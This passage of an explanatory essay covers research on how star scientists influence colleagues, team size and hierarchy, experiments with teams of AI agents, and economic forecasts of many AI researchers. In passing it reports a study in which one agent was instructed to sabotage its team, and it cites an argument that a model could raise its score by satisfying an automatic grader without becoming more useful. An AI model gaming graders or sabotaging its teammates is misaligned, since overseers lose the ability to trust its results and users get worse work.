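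An ordinary company would have little reason to pay for research on those terms, but AT&T could do so because its customers covered the cost and no competitor could use the discoveries to take its telephone business. The arrangement may have been good value for the country, but neither study compares the benefits of the research with what customers paid for it.

Other companies have had trouble reproducing these conditions. In the 1970s Xerox, which dominated the photocopier market, set up a research centre in Palo Alto that developed the laser printer and much of the modern personal computer. Xerox made a great deal of money from the printer, but other companies earned most of the profits from the computer. AT&T had been able to use many kinds of invention in its own network, while Xerox would have had to build a new business to sell computers.

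Scientists are also harder to keep. In 1945 a physicist who wanted to work on semiconductors had few better places to go than Bell Labs. By the late 1950s he could join a start-up and own part of it. Shockley's company lost eight of its best people in 1957, when they left to found Fairchild.

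## Whether great scientists make those around them better

Bell Labs chose its scientists carefully, so its successes can't show how much the scientists gained from one another. Researchers have looked for better evidence in the careers of hundreds of prizewinners and thousands of their students and colleagues.

The best-known figure comes from *Scientific Elite* (1977), by the American sociologist Harriet Zuckerman. Of the 92 people who had won a Nobel Prize in science by 1972 for work they did in the United States, 48 (52 per cent) had worked under older laureates as students or junior colleagues. Zuckerman interviewed 41 laureates. Those who had worked under laureates said they had mainly learned how to recognise an important problem and how good an answer had to be, and that facts were the least of what they had learned.

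### From Thomson to Rutherford's students

The physicist J. J. Thomson, who discovered the electron, directed the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge until 1919. Ernest Rutherford came from New Zealand in 1895 as one of Thomson's first research students from outside Cambridge. Rutherford won a Nobel Prize in 1908, discovered the atomic nucleus in Manchester and then succeeded Thomson at the Cavendish. Eleven future Nobel laureates worked under him during his career. According to the Nuclear Museum, they included James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron in 1932, and John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who split the atom with a particle accelerator.

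Francis Aston's career shows one way a great scientist could help an assistant. Aston was Thomson's assistant from 1909 until the First World War, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Atop the Physics Wave*. In that job he improved a method of analysing charged particles with electric and magnetic fields. He turned it into the mass spectrometer, which separates atoms of the same element by weight, and won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

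But able students also sought out famous laboratories. Walton, in *Scintillating Days With Rutherford*, recalled that after graduating in Dublin in 1926 he naturally wanted to go to Cambridge, where Rutherford was in charge. A student with the ability and ambition to get there might have done well under someone else.

### The Nobel family tree

*Nature*'s guide *How To Win A Nobel* (2024) reported that 702 of the 736 people who had won Nobel prizes in science and economics by 2023 belonged to one academic family, linked by teacher-student relationships. The essay *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people* credits this family with much of the past century's progress. The figure is much less striking given how such family trees are constructed.

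In *The Nobel family*, the economist Richard Tol (2024) had already linked 696 of 727 laureates. (The nine winners of 2023 account for the difference between the totals.) He added each laureate's teachers, then their teachers' teachers, until the laureate joined the main tree, stopping after four generations if he found no connection. The tree goes back 33 generations, to Erasmus. Some 668 laureates descend from Emmanuel Stupanus, a seventeenth-century professor in Basel best known for opposing empirical evidence in medicine.

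Academic lines traced back that far are very likely to meet. If every scientist had two teachers, each would have up to 1,024 academic ancestors ten generations back, but seventeenth-century Europe had few professors. Most physicists and chemists without prizes would probably belong to the same tree. Tol did not trace a comparison group of such scientists, so we can't tell whether 96 per cent is unusually high.

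Counts of descendants can mislead in a similar way. Lord Rayleigh, who ran the Cavendish before Thomson, has 228 laureates among his academic descendants, more than any other laureate. But Thomson was the only one he trained himself, and the other 227 are Thomson's descendants. Even direct students are hard to count. Tol counts nine laureates among Thomson's students and the *Nature* guide lists eleven, probably because they use different standards for how much contact makes someone a student.

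Close relationships are more informative. Tol found 360 professor-student pairs in which both won. *Mentorship, memory, and honor* describes another network study, which found that laureates had significantly more laureates among their academic ancestors and descendants than other scientists did. The clustering is real, but it has weakened. The share of laureates with no laureate ancestor has been roughly steady since about 1950, even though the number of past winners who could have taught them keeps growing.

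### Selection, teaching and access

Great scientists may have successful students because they choose the best ones, teach them well, or help them get posts and prizes. Zuckerman thought selection was mutual, with masters and promising students seeking each other out. Bukodi (2024), in *Social stratification in science*, found the same process in two case studies from Cambridge.

Laureates can also nominate people for the prize. Tol thinks they have sometimes used this to favour their former students, and he says his family tree can't distinguish excellence from nepotism. *Nobel begets Nobel* (2022) lists 27 economists who won after their laureate professors, while *The Process and Dynamics of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, 1969-2026* (2026) lists only eight who won after their own students. This difference doesn't show whether nominations helped the students, because professors are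 usually older and would tend to win first even if nominations had no influence.

Arnold Sommerfeld, Heisenberg's teacher in Munich, trained seven Nobel laureates but never won the prize himself, despite receiving more nominations than anyone else. His students therefore can't have owed their success to a laureate's patronage, though he was influential in other ways.

#### Matching mentors with similar records

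*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) tried to isolate the effect of teaching. It used records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published about 1.17 million papers between 1960 and 2017. Mentors were put into groups of six who looked almost identical on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize, though not necessarily a Nobel.

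Ma and colleagues reasoned that mentors with the same record should attract equally good students. If the future prizewinner's students did better, the likely reason was a skill the other mentors lacked. Of the prizewinner's students, they included only those who had graduated before the prize, so none could have chosen the mentor because of it.

| Student's achievement | Ratio in the raw data | Ratio after adjustment |
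|---|---|---|
| Winning a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Election to the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Both of these, and citations in the top quarter of the field | 5.4 | 1.5 |

The ratios compare the future prizewinners' students with those of the other mentors. The adjusted ratios, which allow for factors such as the student's own citations and co-authors, are much smaller than the raw ones and fairly uncertain. Their standard errors imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 1.5 to 2.9 for prizes and 1.03 to 2.0 for the National Academy.

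The adjustment may remove some of a mentor's effect, because a good mentor could be the reason a student has many citations. Even with the matching, the future winners may have attracted better applicants, because students and their professors often know who is doing the most original work long before a prize committee does.

Ma and colleagues have some evidence against this. The two groups of students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, and a comparison of IQ data for some of them found no significant difference. For about ten years the future prizewinners' students received fewer citations than the others, 28 a year against 37, and then they overtook them. This would make sense if they had learned to take on harder problems that took longer to produce results.

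But by then some of their mentors had won prizes and could do more to help them. Ma and colleagues also found much the same raw ratios among students who had graduated at least ten years before the prize. That makes it less likely that the mentor's fame got them their first posts, but it doesn't rule out help with nominations later. The study is good evidence that something besides visible selection matters, but weaker evidence that the rest is all teaching.

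The most successful students worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them, so they do not seem to have succeeded simply by continuing a famous person's research. There are important exceptions. Chadwick, for example, discovered the neutron, which Rutherford had predicted, while working in Rutherford's laboratory.

Students also did better when their mentor had fewer of them. Similarly, Malmgren (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, found that mathematicians whose mentors trained few students went on to train 37 per cent more students than expected. The number of students a mathematician trains doesn't measure how well they are trained, but both results suggest that a great scientist's attention is limited and that each student would get less of it if there were more of them.

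Having more than one mentor may help too. *Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level* cites a 2018 study of nearly 19,000 researchers in which postdoctoral mentors mattered more than doctoral ones, mainly when the trainee combined ideas from both. Heisenberg also had several mentors.

### What happens when a star dies

Established scientists are harder to study than students, because they choose their collaborators and often change them. The unexpected deaths of star scientists provide natural experiments, as the dismissals of 1933 did.

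In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who had died early and unexpectedly. These co-authors published 5 to 8 per cent less, weighted by quality, than the co-authors of similar stars who lived, and the decline lasted. It depended more on how close a co-author's subject was to the star's than on whether the two worked in the same place. This suggests that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas. It also fits Waldinger's finding that established professors did no worse after losing colleagues in their own department.

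A fall of 5 to 8 per cent each can add up, because a star may have many co-authors. If 50 people each lose that much, the total equals the whole output of two and a half to four of them.

Some productive scientists help their colleagues less than this. In *Reconceptualizing Stars* (2012), Alexander Oettl measured scientists' helpfulness by how often other people's papers thanked them, then studied the co-authors of 149 scientists who had died. After the death of a very helpful scientist, the quality of the co-authors' work fell, but not the quantity. Neither changed after the death of a scientist who was productive but unhelpful. Criticism and advice mattered more than sharing materials or doing technical work. An institute that recruits only on publication records could therefore miss the people who would help their colleagues most.

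#### Newcomers to the field

A star scientist can also keep other people out of a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied how research fields changed after 452 leading life scientists died early. They grouped papers into fields by similarity, regardless of who wrote them, and compared these fields with ones whose stars were still alive.

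The star's collaborators published much less in the field afterwards. But papers by everyone else increased by about 8 per cent, and an unusually large share of these became highly cited. Many of the authors were new to the field and drew on different earlier research.

The title of "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" comes from Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. However, few of the star scientists in the study were editing journals or sitting on funding committees when they died, so most were not directly shutting anyone out. Outsiders may have thought it pointless to challenge them. After a star died, outsiders were slower to enter fields where the star's former collaborators still controlled journals or grants.

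The study is good evidence that scientists explore fewer approaches than they could when one figure dominates their field. It does not show that the stars had done more harm than good. A scientist who moves into a field after its star dies presumably stops working on something else, and the study can't measure what that other field lost. It also doesn't show what the star's field would have been like if the star had never built it.

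### What a department gains by hiring one

Universities often hope that hiring a star will improve the whole department. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl tested this in evolutionary biology in *How Stars Matter* (2017). They separated a star's effect on existing colleagues from the effect on whom the department hired next.

Existing staff who worked on related subjects published more, but those in other subjects published less, so overall productivity stayed roughly the same. The main benefit was that the department attracted better recruits afterwards, especially if it had been mid-ranked. German departments attracted worse recruits after 1933.

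As in Germany, most of those recruits would otherwise have worked elsewhere, so the gain to science as a whole may be close to zero. The gain would be larger if scientists in related subjects became more productive together, as the evolutionary biologists did, without the losses to everyone else.

### Influence through networks of collaborators

Most of these studies cover only a star's immediate colleagues. In *Strategic Interactions in Science and Technology Networks*, Balzer and Benlahlou (2026) used cancer papers and patents to estimate how influence spreads further. Their measure of a scientist's position counts direct collaborators, then collaborators' collaborators, and so on, with less weight at each step. Suppose the weight is 0.05 per step and a scientist has five collaborators with ten links each. The direct links add 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the score, and the second step adds 50 ×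 0.05² = 0.125, half as much.

Scientists and inventors in better-connected positions produced more, and the effect also held for those who had not collaborated with prominent people. Publishing more led researchers to patent more, but patenting had no detectable effect on their publications.

Productive people attract collaborators, as the Brazilian data suggested, so a simple correlation would prove little. Balzer and Benlahlou therefore used characteristics such as a shared institution to predict who would work together, and based their estimates on the predicted links. This helps, but even so, colleagues at a rich hospital may publish a lot because they share its equipment and patients. The evidence from deaths is more convincing because it does not depend on predicting who will work together.

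### Whether stars mainly teach, attract or block

A university that hires a star scientist gains mainly from the recruits who follow. For science as a whole, teaching is probably the most valuable effect, because a student who learns to choose better problems can use that skill anywhere for forty years. Established colleagues benefit less, and they seem to gain mostly from close collaboration or advice and little from just working in the same building.

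The places where laureates trained and worked fit this view. *At what institutions did Nobel laureates do their prize-winning work?* (Schlagberger, Bornmann and Bauer, 2016) covers all 155 science laureates from 1994 to 2014. Fourteen had earned their doctorates at Harvard, but only four did their prize-winning research there. Cambridge had the most laureates doing such research, with eight, followed by Berkeley and Bell Labs with six each. Harvard had its pick of applicants, so its 14 doctorates can't all be credited to its teaching. But most future laureates evidently did not need to stay near their teachers to do their best work.

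Blocking seems to be the smallest of the three effects, though it is the hardest to see while the star is alive. It also partly results from the other two. A star who trains many students and attracts many followers fills a field with people who think alike, and that may be what discourages outsiders from entering.

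## What happens when a research group grows

A star who attracts many followers also makes the group bigger, which gives it more skills and lets it try more approaches at once. If one researcher has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40 per cent for ten working independently and more than 99 per cent for a hundred. But if all hundred try the same approach and it can't work, they will all fail.

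### The number of links

People in a group also have to know what the others are doing. If everyone keeps in touch with everyone else, a group of n people has n(n−1)/2 links to maintain. Ten people have 45 links and a thousand have 499,500, so the group that is a hundred times larger has about 11,000 times as many.

A hierarchy removes most of the links between people in a large group. Suppose a thousand people form a hundred teams of ten. Everyone talks to the rest of their own team, and the hundred team leaders talk to one another. There are 4,500 links within the teams and 4,950 between the leaders. The total is 9,450, less than 2 per cent of the 499,500 links there would be if everyone talked to everyone else.

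The drawback of these savings is that news from an ordinary member of one team can reach an ordinary member of another only through two leaders. If each leader passes on 80 per cent of what matters, 64 per cent arrives. Leaders often can't tell which details someone in another team needs. Each leader also has 108 people to keep up with, which leaves little time for research. Another layer of managers would reduce that number, but information could then get lost at more steps. Wartime laboratories such as Los Alamos partly avoided these problems by letting scientists talk across the formal structure.

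### Size, hierarchy and distance in human teams

The best-known evidence on team size comes from citations. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects, in work that *Nature* published in 2019. They checked whether later papers cited a paper alone or together with the work it had built on. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it along with its sources, and 20 cite only the sources, its disruption score is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. The score runs from 1, for a paper that completely replaces its predecessors, to −1, for one that develops them. Good work can score low. Wolfgang Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize for a 1995 experiment on a new state of matter, and later papers almost always cite it together with earlier work.

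Wu and colleagues found that solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5 per cent most cited, but 72 per cent more likely to write one among the 5 per cent most disruptive. Teams of ten had more highly cited papers but very few of the most disruptive ones. When the researchers compared papers by the same scientist, allowing for subject, nearly two-thirds of the difference in disruptiveness remained, so it can't be only that adventurous people prefer to work alone. However, small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones.

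Researchers dispute this measure of disruption. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) corrects for the longer reference lists of large teams and finds the opposite result. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) defends the original result.

Hierarchy may matter as well as size. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used 89,575 published statements of who did what on a paper to work out the share of authors who had led the research, such as by designing it or writing it up. They trained a model to estimate this share for 16.4 million other papers. The estimates are fairly rough, as their correlation with the reported shares was 0.66. Flat teams, in which many members lead, produced more novel and more disruptive papers than tall ones. Tall teams' papers were cited more in the first ten years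 but less after twenty. Leaders published more in tall teams than in flat ones, and junior members published less.

The same person tended to do more disruptive work in a flatter team than in a more hierarchical one of the same size. But a routine project may need more people to collect data and fewer to think about it, in which case the project determines the hierarchy. The result also depends on how researchers define a leader, since *Not Just Large* (2026) notes that different definitions have led to opposite conclusions about hierarchy and innovation. The share of teams in which fewer than half the authors lead rose from 50 per cent in 1950 to 70 per cent in 2015.

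Distance seems to have a smaller effect than the raw figures suggest. Lin, Frey and Wu studied 20 million papers and 4 million patents in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2022). Among papers whose authors all worked in the same city, 28 per cent had a disruption score above zero, compared with 22 per cent when the authors were more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents the figures were 67 and 55 per cent. After adjusting for field, period, team size and the individual authors, they found a smaller gap, with 20.4 against 19.5 per cent for papers and 58.2 against 56.5 per cent for patents.

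Distance had a larger effect on who helped to conceive the research. The same scientist did so on 63 per cent of papers written with local colleagues but only 51 per cent of those written with remote ones. In remote teams, the least and most cited authors were especially unlikely to develop an idea together. Young scientists learn to choose problems partly by developing ideas with experienced ones, so remote work may harm them more than the paper.

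Zheng and Hou (2025), in *Synergy, not size*, tried to calculate the best team size for each field from 14.3 million papers. Their formula for the payoff from a team of g people is

R(g) = α g^β e^(−γ(g−1))

where α sets the overall scale, β measures how quickly the benefits grow with size and γ how quickly coordination costs grow. The payoff is highest when g = β/γ, which is about four people in geology and five in materials science. However, Zheng and Hou inferred these payoffs from how common each team size is, on the assumption that scientists choose sensibly. Their curves therefore say more about scientists' habits than about what works best.

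They also found that papers with "key authors", such as people with a record of disruptive work, had disruption scores 561 per cent higher than other papers. Scores are often close to zero, so a small difference can be a very large percentage. Unsurprisingly, people who have written disruptive papers write more of them. But highly cited authors lowered a paper's score.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

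Researchers can give the same problem to many groups of AI agents and vary almost nothing but the number of agents in each group, which nobody can do with a hundred laboratories of human scientists. AI agents are models that use tools to carry out long tasks with little human help.

Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents never communicated. In the second, they all communicated with each other. In the third, they communicated only with a manager, and the fourth combined a manager with some direct contact between agents. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less.

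| Type of task | Success rate of one agent | Change with a team, from worst kind to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. The Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and moved the stone into place. A managed team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Averaged over all the tasks, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents.

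Coordination took many extra turns. Teams whose agents never communicated took 58 per cent more turns than a single agent, and teams with both a manager and direct contact between agents took 515 per cent more. The number of turns rose roughly as the 1.7 power of the number of agents, so doubling the team from four agents to eight roughly tripled the turns. Measured by the extra work that failures caused, teams without communication multiplied errors 17 times and managed teams 4.4 times. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, typically to 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

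These models date from 2025, and the largest teams had nine agents. The fixed budget also made it hard for teams to beat a single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) explains why with a result from information theory. A summary of an agent's notes can't contain more information about the answer than the notes do, so an agent that can use all the notes should do at least as well as one that gets only the summary. But a single agent can't always use all its notes well, especially in a long search with many possible approaches.

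#### When sharing discoveries helps

Communication was much more useful in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026). The study gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, 25 unfamiliar computer games whose rules the agents had to discover. The copies had no manager and shared a log of what they had tried. Teams of five completed 8.0 per cent of the games. When five agents worked separately, at least one succeeded 2.2 per cent of the time, and it took 33 separate agents to match the team.

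A team of five agents used almost twice as much text as five separate agents, but matching the team's results took 33 separate agents, which used 4.9 times as much text as the team. With small text budgets, the separate agents did better because the benefits of teamwork did not yet make up for the effort of coordinating. Almost all the team's extra successes came from a few games, so the average effect is not typical of most games.

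Park and colleagues also had four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spend 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits. Working as a team, the copies got it down to 1,957 bytes. The best human version was 2,461 bytes, and the best version by an agent working separately was 3,160. In both experiments the agents could measure whether a new idea was an improvement. On a set of computer tasks where feedback was less clear, two communicating agents did no better than two separate ones.

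#### Ten teams of ten

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested much larger groups in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026). They ran up to a hundred copies of a small AI model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, which ranged from mathematical proofs to finding security flaws. A program scored every attempt and kept the best. Ten separate teams of ten beat a hundred separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their average advantage across all 12 was 27 per cent. The ten teams also beat a single team of a hundred, by 8 to 30 per cent, on all four tasks used for that comparison.

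The explanation is mostly statistical. The best of several attempts beats the average attempt by an amount that depends on how much they vary. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred is 2.51 above it. On one machine-learning task, the calculation looks like this:

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Expected best with 100 agents |
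|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7 |
| Teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1 |

Working together raised the average so much that having fewer attempts hardly mattered. The predicted advantage was 13 per cent, and the measured advantage was 17 per cent. A single team of a hundred makes only one attempt, so it can't gain from picking the best of several. Its average also fell as it grew from 64 agents to a hundred, which Wang and colleagues attribute to agents copying one another until they all pursue the same solution. But they ran only a few teams this large, and the shared forum's index no longer showed every post, so a better forum might have helped.

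Wang and colleagues compared teams of ten agents with and without a manager on several tasks, and the managed teams did worse. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5. Workers in the managed teams had to wait for instructions and could learn of each other's findings only through the manager. In the Google and MIT study, however, managed teams had done best at financial analysis. A manager probably helps when the parts of a job are clear at the start, and gets in the way when any worker might find something that changes what the others should do next.

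A few better agents can replace a larger number of weaker ones, up to a point. A team of ten small models cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Teams of the small model that cost the same as five Sol agents did better than those five on four of eight tasks.

### Copies of one model

Most of these teams consisted of copies of one model, and copies communicate more easily than people. They have the same training, use words in the same way and can read each other's complete notes in seconds. With a shared log, a thousand agents need only a thousand connections, one each, instead of the 499,500 it would take to connect every pair.

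The amount of reading still grows with the square of the group's size. If each of a thousand agents writes a 200-word report every hour and reads all the others, the group reads about 200 million words an hour. Somebody must decide what to leave out, which brings back one of the drawbacks of hierarchy. But short messages may often be enough. In *TeamGym* (2026), agents with different information about a legal problem succeeded 55.3 per cent of the time when messages were limited to 32 tokens, or about 25 words, and 78.6 per cent of the time when the limit was 128 tokens. Raising the limit to 256 tokens brought no further gain.

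Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, which greatly reduces the value of asking many of them for an opinion. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply a standard formula from survey statistics to this problem. If the errors of any two members of a group have a correlation of ρ, then N opinions are worth only as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large the group becomes, this number can't exceed 1/ρ.

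*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.9 between two answers from the same model and 0.6 between answers from different models on problems that require a rough numerical estimate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

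| Correlation of errors | Value of 10 opinions | Value of 1,000 opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (typical human forecasters) | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 (different small models) | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 (copies of one small model) | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A thousand copies estimating the same number are therefore little more useful than one, and would be less useful than five equally good people who think independently. The exact figures will differ for other models and questions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) found the same pattern with 13 small models. Errors that a model repeated every time made up about 87 per cent of the total squared error on estimation problems, so averaging many answers reduced the typical error by only about 6 per cent.

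Discussion doesn't necessarily fix this. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that thirty copies debating difficult multiple-choice questions produced no more variety of answers than a single copy. In some of their tests, agents improved almost as much when they saw answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that most of the benefit came from thinking again.

Mixing different models helps, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, so mixing may help less as models improve. Mixed teams also have trouble using their best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of four different models did 6 to 41 per cent worse than their strongest member, even when told which member that was. The agents looked for a compromise between the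 expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. Human teams usually defer to an expert once they know who it is. The agents' tendency to compromise did, however, limit the damage from a member instructed to sabotage the team.

Shared mistakes matter much less when something outside the group can check the answer. On school mathematics problems, Fortuna and Bertalanič's models were right 34 per cent of the time on average. Among thirty copies, at least one was right on 54 per cent of the problems, but a majority vote was barely more accurate than a single copy. A program that could recognise correct answers would have raised the score to 54 per cent.

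Copies working together can overcome what looks like a shared blind spot. In one of Park and colleagues' games, 64 copies working alone all failed, but teams of five won 13 times out of 20. The copies could see when they had completed a level, so the whole team could build on one copy's lucky discovery. Copies choosing a research problem would get no such quick signal, and a thousand of them could easily agree on the wrong one.

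## What the human cases suggest about many superhuman AI researchers

In 2012 the computer engineer Wei Dai asked what a country could achieve with thousands of John von Neumanns. Dai proposed cloning him 100,000 times and raising the clones to work together on a single goal. Dai put the cost at $10 million per clone and about $100 billion in total, roughly as much as the Apollo programme. At that price, however, $100 billion would pay for only 10,000 clones. Dai thought the project would give any country a reasonable chance of an unbeatable lead in whatever technologies turned out to matter most.

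The clones would probably be less able than the original, because cloning repeats a person's genes but not his upbringing or luck. Suppose von Neumann was one in a billion, or six standard deviations above average. If genes explain half of the variation in ability, the clones would average three standard deviations above, which about one person in 700 reaches. If genes explain 80 per cent, the clones would average 4.8, which about one in a million reaches. That would still be an extraordinary group. But university mathematicians tutored von Neumann when he was a boy, and no country could find tutors like them for 10,000 children. The clones would also take about twenty years to grow up.

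Copying an AI model avoids these problems, because each copy has everything the original learned and can start work at once. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the possible result in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagined a model that was smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and could work on its own for weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He repeated this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that he thought such AI might arrive within one or two years.

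A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, but Amodei does not expect them to transform the world in days. Faster thinking doesn't make cells grow faster, for example, and physicists can't choose between some theories until they have more accelerator data. He expects powerful AI to produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in about ten. This forecast assumes steeply diminishing returns, since millions of fast copies would speed up biology only five to ten times.

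Amodei bases his optimism about biology on how its big discoveries happened. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make them ten times as often. A small number of people make most of these discoveries, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

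This is reasonable evidence that biology is short of ingenuity as well as equipment. But a scientist who makes one discovery also gets money and good students, which make the next discovery easier. It is also easy to exaggerate the delay, because an idea often looks obvious only afterwards, as von Neumann's minimax theorem did to Maurice Fréchet. Biologists spent part of those 25 years doing experiments to learn what CRISPR did in bacteria. Better biologists might have chosen the experiments more quickly, but they could not have skipped them all.

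### Arguments for diminishing returns

In 2026, the economist Noah Smith collected several arguments that extra intelligence might add little. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, but most people's daily lives had hardly changed. François Chollet, an AI researcher, compares becoming more intelligent to making a ball rounder, which helps little once the ball is almost a perfect sphere. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trained people are already close to the limit in tasks such as forecasting elections, because chance causes most of the remaining errors. Von Neumann's hope of steering the weather failed for a similar reason.

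These arguments are stronger for elections than for science. An AI model settled a question that human mathematicians had failed to answer for 87 years, which should not have been possible if they were already close to the limit. Smith himself thinks AI could greatly raise productivity even if it never becomes much cleverer than people, mainly because anyone with enough money can buy more of it. A country might be able to double its data centres in a year, which it can't do with its scientists.

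Another objection is that intelligence can't make up for missing data. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI models get good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs they have nothing to practise on. The internet contains plenty of advice on negotiating but few complete records of negotiations and their results. Programming is an exception because programmers have published so much of their work. Copies working in a closed data centre could invent practice problems but could not tell whether solving them meant success in the real world. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. A model that trained itself to satisfy such a grader could raise its score without becoming more useful.

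Reed supports this mostly with examples, and he is arguing against the idea that AI could become superhuman at everything without leaving the data centre. His argument is weaker against AI that works with laboratories and customers. But Bletchley Park is a good example of the problem. In 1942 it had some of the best codebreakers in the world, and they still needed a captured codebook to read the U-boats' messages.

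### How far thinking can replace equipment

Much of this dispute is about how easily extra thinking can replace equipment. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which appears in a standard formula for output:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is research output, L is research labour (human or AI), and K is equipment, such as laboratories or computing power ("compute"). If σ is below 1, labour and equipment are complements, and the scarcer one limits how much the other can contribute. If σ is above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K.

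Suppose everything starts at 1, and AI then multiplies research labour by 1,000:

| σ | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output if equipment also doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 32 | 45 |
| 2 | 266 | 273 |

In the top row ρ is −1, so output is 1/(½ × 1/1,000 + ½), or just under 2. Even an infinite number of researchers could not raise it above 2, but doubling the equipment would nearly double it. In the bottom row, doubling the equipment adds less than 3 per cent. People who broadly agree about how clever AI will become can therefore disagree by a factor of more than a hundred about how much it will achieve.

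No single value of σ fits all research. Claude Shannon needed almost no equipment for his theory of information. At Los Alamos in the spring of 1945, σ was close to zero, because even a perfect design would have had to wait for plutonium from the factories that took most of the project's money. If a thousandfold increase in labour produced the tenfold speedup that Amodei forecasts for biology, σ would be about 0.83, so even his forecast seems to treat thinking and experiments as complements.

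Another weakness of the formula is that it counts research labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this assumption implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe. A thousand average physicists might never have found Heisenberg's multiplication rule, and a thousand copies of a mediocre AI model might miss a comparable idea.

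### Estimates for AI companies

σ may matter most in AI research, because better AI can help to make still better AI. Researchers, whether human or AI, think of ideas and write code, and compute runs the experiments that test them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The more extra compute per employee a company buys in response to such a change, the easier it must be to replace one with the other. Their estimate of σ, from 27 yearly observations, was 2.58. In the formula above, a thousandfold increase in labour would then produce about 330 times the output.

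Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growth of AI models. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing it on a large one costs far more. So they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Compute had become cheaper, but each of these experiments had become more expensive relative to wages. With this change, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is too close to zero to be distinguished from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

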